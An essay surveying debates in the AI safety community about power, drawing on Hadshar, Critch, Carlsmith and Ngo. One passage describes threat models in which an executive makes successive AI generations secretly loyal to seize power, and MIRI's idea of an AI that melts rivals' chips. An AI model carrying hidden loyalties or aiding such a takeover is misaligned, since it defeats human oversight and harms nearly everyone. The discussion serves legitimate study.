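In December 2025, 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice, interviewed Rose Hadshar about extreme concentrations of power. Hadshar is a researcher at Forethought, which studies how society might handle advanced AI. Her central point is that large projects currently need many people's cooperation, but someone with a large enough AI workforce would not need it. Today, anyone who wants to stage a coup, invade a country or run a company like Amazon has to find people willing to help, and those people can refuse.

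In one of Hadshar's examples, the chief executive of an AI company has its systems make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, and that generation passes the loyalty on to the one after. If the government and the armed forces come to rely on these systems, the executive can use them to seize power. In another example, a head of state openly insists on personally loyal systems and then cancels an election. Hadshar's colleague Tom Davidson had discussed military coups of this kind in an earlier interview.

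Hadshar also worries about slower routes, in which wealth becomes more concentrated and people find it harder to understand what is going on. She imagines an America that still holds elections, but where biased AI systems run by technology companies help choose the candidates. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete over who will give voters the most. A small group decides foreign policy and investment.

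Almost everyone would lose from this, including many people who are powerful today, so one would expect wide resistance. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of the interview, Hadshar accepts that this expectation is the strongest objection. She replies that AI may move faster than courts and legislatures, and that people may be distracted by war or unemployment or unable to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent change. She adds that very high returns on investment could buy off members of the current elite. That last reply is quite persuasive, because such returns would give people with the power to resist a reason not to.

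In the coup examples, AI does exactly what one person wants, which in Critch's terms is successful single/single alignment, and the results are terrible for everyone else. Other scenarios are closer to the multi/multi case. Hadshar describes companies and governments using AI to compete with each other until only a few still matter, though she allows that the process might stop with a fairly broad set of organisations in charge.

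This kind of research had no clear place in Christiano's division between analysing conflict and shifting the balance of power, and few people do it. By one 2026 estimate, perhaps a dozen people worked full-time on extreme power concentration. Unless the field had shrunk since 2021, it was at least as small then. That supports Critch's broader complaint that the communities gave little thought to power, but not any particular explanation of why.

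Measures against concentrated power can also conflict with measures against gradual disempowerment. Hadshar is sceptical of putting all AI development into one Manhattan Project-style organisation. She prefers an international body, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, that buys from several competing developers. This would make it harder for one group to take over, but would keep some of the competition that drives the production web.

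### How much attention the subject gets

Christiano estimated in 2021 that multi-agent questions made up less than 2% of NeurIPS papers and 10–20% of the two communities' work. Nobody seems to have repeated the estimate, but two newer figures give a rough idea of the more recent shares.

The first comes from a yearly review of technical AI safety. According to its *Methodology* page, the 2025 edition has about 800 links and a new section called "Multi-agent First". That section lists 62 outputs, a little under 8% of the total. Only 24 of these, or 3% of the total, fall under theory or tools for aligning multiple AIs. The rest cover topics such as whose values an AI should follow and how to align institutions. These shares are approximate because one work can appear under several headings.

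The 8% share is below Christiano's range, but this doesn't show that interest fell. The review leaves out policy and strategy, where much of the work on competition and agreements belongs, and it counts a short blog post the same as a year-long project. The new section doesn't prove that interest grew either, since the reviewers also reorganised their categories and searched harder than before. They didn't compile funding figures, so the review can't show what share of the money goes to multi-agent questions.

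The other figure covers papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified them by title and abstract, and identified 2,328 as AI safety papers. It assigned 45 of those, or 1.9%, to multi-agent safety. Christiano's similar figure for NeurIPS isn't comparable, because he was estimating a share of all papers, not of safety papers. The 1.9% also isn't a good measure of the two communities, because most of the safety papers had no identified connection to a safety organisation or funder.

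In the same count, safety papers rose from 26 in 2020 to 999 in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. Multi-agent research could therefore have grown a lot and still be a small part of the field. Some people also appear in more than one line of work. Kulveit contributed to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and the yearly review lists both Kulveit and Hammond on its page for the agenda *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*.

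### Critch's influence

Critch's work influenced this research, but there is little sign that his June 2021 essay did. Hammond and colleagues cite ARCHES, his 2023 paper with Russell and several of his technical papers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the first two and a 2024 post by Critch. Neither group cites the June essay. Both groups were willing to cite forum posts, so they probably left it out because an essay about a community's blind spots has little to offer a paper about how AI might cause harm. The essay may still have persuaded some readers to work on the subject, which citations would not show.

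Some of the research also began before Critch's critique. Hammond and colleagues name a 2019 paper by David Manheim as the work most similar to theirs, and they call a 2020 research agenda by Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk "highly relevant". Kulveit and colleagues trace part of their argument to writers close to the rationality community. In 2016, Scott Alexander discussed automated corporations that form self-sufficient parts of the economy. In 2019, Christiano warned of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which AI gets better at pursuing whatever people can measure.

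The later growth in multi-agent research doesn't settle whether bias had held it back. By 2025, AI agents were trading assets worth millions of dollars and recommending actions to military commanders. That would have given researchers a reason to study multi-agent problems whether they had earlier ignored them out of bias or because such systems hardly existed.

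## Later arguments about how the community handles power

Specialists made little use of Critch's June 2021 essay, *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, but it did fairly well on LessWrong. By May 2025, it had 189 points and 26 comments, which ranked it around 73rd among the forum's posts from 2021. Critch's production web story, posted two months earlier, did better, with 271 points and 64 comments. The story also had an entry in LessWrong's yearly review, in which users pick out older posts that have lasted. The June essay had no entry, but about half of the posts ranked near it had none either.

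Points are a poor guide to influence. Critch's forum announcement of his 2023 paper with Stuart Russell got one comment and 64 points, about a third of the June essay's score, but later researchers cite the paper rather than the essay. Readers can also enjoy hearing that the community has a blind spot without agreeing, or without changing what they work on.

Few later posts link to the essay. *How to become an AI safety researcher* (2022), a career guide, cites it to support the modest point that technical researchers may know little about how people will develop and deploy powerful AI, or about what would be good for a society, and so may miss something important. The guide describes a lack of knowledge, which can be explained without bias.

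*AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) mentions Critch's call for work on multi/multi scenarios, then makes an argument meant to apply to any number of AI systems. Courts, governments and Google's search engine all need people to keep them running. AI may make possible powerful systems that run without people, and people could then improve every part of them by trial and error. Humans would gain power quickly, at least for a while, and past gains in human power have raised existential risk. The essay compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly gets vast wealth and the ability to remake the world.

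Less than three months after Critch's critique, a LessWrong writer made power central to the case for worrying about AI. But the writer's comparison uses a single teenager with no rivals, so it leaves out the question of which people gain the power, which Critch thought the community neglected.

### Critch's position from 2023 to 2024

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch (2023) complained that nobody seemed able to remember his views, because they didn't match those of any particular tribe. In the post's full title, he asked for more empathy, more unification of concerns and less vilification of OpenAI. The June essay had given no probability of extinction, but by 2023 he expected a roughly 50% chance of extinction from interactions among many AI systems, some years after developers had made each system "safe" individually.

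One reader asked why people with safe and very capable AI systems couldn't ask them to solve the bargaining problem between companies or countries. The reader answered that the systems might be bad at it, since bargaining is partly a philosophical problem, and that developers should therefore try to make AI good at philosophy. The question is a serious challenge to the 50% figure, because Critch is right only if the systems fail to find an agreement that everyone prefers to disaster, or if their owners refuse it. Owners might well refuse if each expected to win.

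In June 2024 Critch published *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, and in its subtitle he called purely technical safety a myth. He argued that whether a safety technique makes anyone safer depends on the people and institutions that use it. This extended his 2021 argument from alignment research that ignores multiple parties to technical safety work in general. The post reached 368 points and has three reviews, more than anything else he posted on LessWrong between December 2022 and March 2026. It may have been more popular because he criticised an idea rather than the forum's readers, although by 2024 those readers had also seen companies race to release chatbots.

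That October, Critch explained why he was working on AI in health care. His profile lists him as chief executive of Encultured AI and as working about one day a week at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He was still interested in bias in December 2024, when he posted a passage on cognitive biases and AI risk. He had cut the passage from a 2018 draft of ARCHES, so this kind of explanation had appealed to him well before the June essay.

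### "Whose values?" as a technical question

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later described the same impatience with "whose values?" questions that Critch remembered feeling. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he caricatures Yudkowsky's followers as replying, "You're fighting over the poisoned banana!" Carlsmith partly sympathizes with them, since the question can divide people and encourage a race, and the answer won't matter if everyone dies. The caricature supports Critch's memory of the reaction but doesn't show how common it was.

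Carlsmith then argues that the question bears on the case for alignment itself. Yudkowsky holds that human value is fragile, so a powerful AI with slightly wrong goals would create a future with almost nothing of worth in it. The reasoning is that two goals can agree in ordinary situations and diverge in extreme ones. Carlsmith borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines around San Francisco. Several lines share track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger can take any of them. After that, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

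This reasoning applies to people as well as machines. Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future include people repeating one perfect experience forever, and people living in simulations without contact with reality. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with such a future. If small differences in values are fatal under extreme optimisation, Yudkowsky ought to fear what these friends would do with enough power, much as he fears an AI. One could answer that people would come to agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

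He thinks many people would do far better than a misaligned AI and that the argument's assumptions are open to question, so he doesn't conclude that most people would be as bad. But the comparison creates a problem for anyone who dismisses "whose values?" as a distraction. Either value is so fragile that aligning an AI with one person doesn't guarantee a good future for everyone else, or it is less fragile and an AI with slightly wrong values may be less dangerous than Yudkowsky believes.

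Critch's essay gave no examples of what the community lost through its impatience, and this is a fairly good one. People who refused to discuss the question missed a way to test their own argument. The loss wasn't permanent, since Carlsmith raised the question in the same circles.

### Ngo's charge of power-seeking

In 2024 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", an accusation that sounds like the opposite of Critch's. He meant that the community tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples included raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, trying to control how AI systems get their values, recruiting students, and favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. He thought the community did this more than most advocacy groups because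 it judges actions by their consequences, feels great urgency and focuses on elites.

Outsiders can't easily check motives, so they look at who gains power. Ngo thought this explained some of the hostility towards AI safety, including attacks on billionaires' philanthropy and the rise of an "accelerationist" movement that favours open-source AI. He thought it also explained why people ask whose values AI will serve. Critch had taken that question as a way of changing the subject, but Ngo considered it a sensible defence against people who want control and say they will use it well.

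Critch expected power struggles to get harder as people who are extremely good at winning them began to take AI seriously. He advised the community to inform the public, work on preventing concentrated power, and care more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI. Above all, he wanted people to stop thinking that their job is to "ensure" a good outcome, because that leads them to try to control everyone who might spoil the plan.

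Commenters objected that the term "power-seeking" was too broad, since it would cover someone who goes to a networking event hoping for a job in housing policy. One asked how Ngo knew that the AI safety community sought more power than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society. Ngo replied that he had said "most" groups, not all, and that movements differ in too many ways to compare easily. That is a reasonable defence of a tentative claim, but his ranking of the AI safety community against other movements is still only an impression.

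Others pointed out that his employer was seeking far more power than any advocacy group, and that some of the behaviour he described was an attempt to stop it. He added a note about his job. The complaint is a reason to check his choice of examples, but it doesn't make them false.

People also disagreed about whether "the community" exists. One commenter said that Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, could not receive money from Open Philanthropy, then a major effective altruist funder, and so did not belong to the same power base. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian telling a Muslim neighbour that he has nothing to do with the Baptists. Outsiders see shared friends, motives and policies, and consider the internal quarrels small.

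### How both diagnoses could be true

A group can gain power without thinking much about power. A donor funds a promising institute, the institute places a graduate in a government office, and that graduate recommends a colleague. Each step makes sense on its own, and nobody has to ask how the steps look together to outsiders. If the people involved also find power a distasteful subject, the backlash is likely to surprise them. One of Ngo's commenters called public relations a complex art and said the community's members were "mostly not even practitioners" of it.

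A more dramatic case is MIRI, which had discussed using a controllable AI to stop anyone else from building a more dangerous one. The standard example was an AI that melts the specialised chips other projects need. Some commenters said it was misleading to call this taking over the world, because MIRI did not want to replace governments and might have left the job to somebody else. Ngo answered that a private group with such a plan would need enough force to defy every government, including its own. Other people would react to that force, whatever the group promised to do with it. Researchers who treat the plan mainly as an engineering problem could work on it for years before considering that reaction.

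The two diagnoses still partly conflict. Christiano said in 2021 that the alignment community did unusually little to shift the balance of power, and Critch thought it disdained people who were skilled at doing so. Ngo says that it gathers power more than most comparable groups do. The choice of comparison explains part of the difference. Critch compared the community with the people who shape world events, and a movement can seek more influence than an environmental charity does while being much less skilled with power than a head of state. The community also grew between 2021 and 2024.

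Their advice is harder to combine. Critch wanted people to be less alarmed by manipulation so that they could think clearly about power. If that worked, some would probably also feel more comfortable pursuing power, which could add to the problem Ngo describes. One commenter suggested that the community get better at winning power struggles, even though that would be uncooperative.

It is also uncertain how much backlash the community caused. Ngo believed that its attacks on open-source AI had helped turn scattered, anonymous accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, into an organised political force. He had met libertarians who moved towards the accelerationists because both opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate large AI models. A critic replied that accelerationists would have fought any serious regulation. Both are probably right about some accelerationists,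 but nobody in the exchange had evidence to show how much of the opposition the community had provoked and how much would have arisen anyway.

### Ngo's later arguments

In 2025 Ngo called for more sociopolitical thinking in AI safety, meaning a better understanding of how politics and institutions work. He wanted to pay people to investigate political questions. A reader worried he would end up paying them to repeat what he already believed, and Ngo said this was a fair complaint and roughly why he hadn't started.

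Readers also tested Ngo's claim about the gap between American and European growth. A commenter replied that from 2000 to 2022 American GDP grew by 55% and the EU's by 35%, but the American population grew by about 20% and the EU's by only 5%. If the American population had grown at Europe's rate, the American economy would have grown by about 36%. Another reader then produced figures showing that American workers had pulled ahead in productivity. The first commenter found that estimates for the 1990s differ widely, with one putting European productivity at 74% of the American level and another at 95%, and amended the original claim. People who had "gone funny in the head" over politics would not have behaved like this, though GDP statistics are an easier test than a question about who should hold power.

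Ngo returned to the subject in 2026, after the research organisation Resolution withdrew its job offer to him. It worried that his public political opinions would make it harder to hire other researchers. He wrote that rationalists and effective altruists are averse to thinking about how incentives and power dynamics skew their own reasoning, and that he had made this mistake himself by accepting the offer too quickly. One commenter found some of his attitudes distasteful and thought Resolution was right to worry about employing him.

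Like much of Critch's essay, this is personal testimony, and it concerns a different weakness. Ngo complains that people fail to notice when their own position distorts their judgement. Resolution considered how outsiders would react, which takes some awareness of power, but someone can be good at that and still miss how their own position affects them.

### Shared norms and open enemies

By 2026, Critch was working on how very different parties might agree on rules. His *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) starts with two people who have to meet in Paris but cannot communicate. Both are likely to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to choose it. Critch applies the same reasoning to morality by imagining members of every kind of civilisation answering the question "Is stealing good or bad?" Each tries to give the most common answer and knows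 that the others are doing the same.

Critch argues that they would call stealing "bad". Any group that makes plans needs to be able to count on its resources, and that argument is short enough for almost anyone to discover. A civilisation that openly approves of stealing is much harder to imagine. Because everyone can expect others to notice this difference, they converge on the same answer, and their confidence grows with the number of participants. Critch hopes that AI systems acting for different users could find shared norms this way without revealing private data.

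One commenter objected that a civilisation that robs its neighbours would find the question unnatural. It would ask separately about stealing from insiders and from outsiders, and might conclude that stealing from outsiders is good. Critch had anticipated part of this objection, writing that such a civilisation already accepts the norm internally and can see that larger groups would need it too. But the objection shows how much the answer depends on who frames the question.

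Critch also accepts that a civilisation can recognise a norm and still break it, which limits how useful the idea is against concentrated power. Norms work best among parties that need each other's cooperation, and Hadshar fears a small group whose AI workforce would let it manage without anyone else's.

Meanwhile, people in AI safety had moved further into open politics. In May 2023 Critch helped advertise for an engineer to build a system for vetting signatures on petitions about AI. Ngo described MIRI, once a research institute, as an advocacy organisation whose preferred policies would strongly centralise power. In 2021 Christiano had described a community that mostly avoids such contests. These examples fit that description poorly, although they are too few to show what share of the community's members take part.

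Critch (2026), in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, worries about the tone of this activism. He distinguishes conflict, in which the parties may still be looking for a deal, from enmity, in which they have generally stopped looking. If someone keeps telling two groups that they want to destroy each other, the groups may come to believe it and act accordingly. His public example is a message from Yudkowsky to Pete Hegseth, the American Secretary of War, claiming that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch guesses that perhaps hundreds of people are promoting enmity around AI to some degree.

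This is a change for both men from 2021, when Yudkowsky mourned a lost common purpose and Critch wanted competition discussed openly. Critch now advises people to consider how often, and where, they mention hostility, even when they are confident it exists. That is close to the early rationalists' reason for silence, but the audience is different. A public message to the head of a military might make a fight worse, whereas a forum post about multi-agent theory was unlikely to start one in 2021.

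One commenter used the relationship between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to show how such restraint could do harm. In this commenter's view, their hostility goes well beyond ordinary competition, yet policymakers and governance researchers make plans that assume their companies can cooperate. If people who know better stay quiet to avoid promoting enmity, those plans will be based on a mistake. This reply is strong because it applies Critch's own complaint from 2021, that avoiding a subject leaves people with a worse picture of the world.

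In another reply, a commenter argued that when only one side treats the other as an enemy, a warning may help the targeted side defend itself. Critch agreed but denied that Yudkowsky was giving such a warning, saying that Yudkowsky had been encouraging hostility towards both Amodei and Hegseth. The commenter reread the message and took it as a general warning to political leaders about AI leaders.

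The most combative commenter wrote that people who insist on building an AI likely to destroy humanity "absolutely are enemies", and that most LessWrong readers were "way too conflict-avoidant". Others replied that many AI researchers sincerely doubt the danger, and that treating them as murderers would harden their views. The post stood at 35 points with 38 comments. One participant who watched the votes swing back and forth concluded that the forum was deeply divided over how harshly to speak about AI developers.
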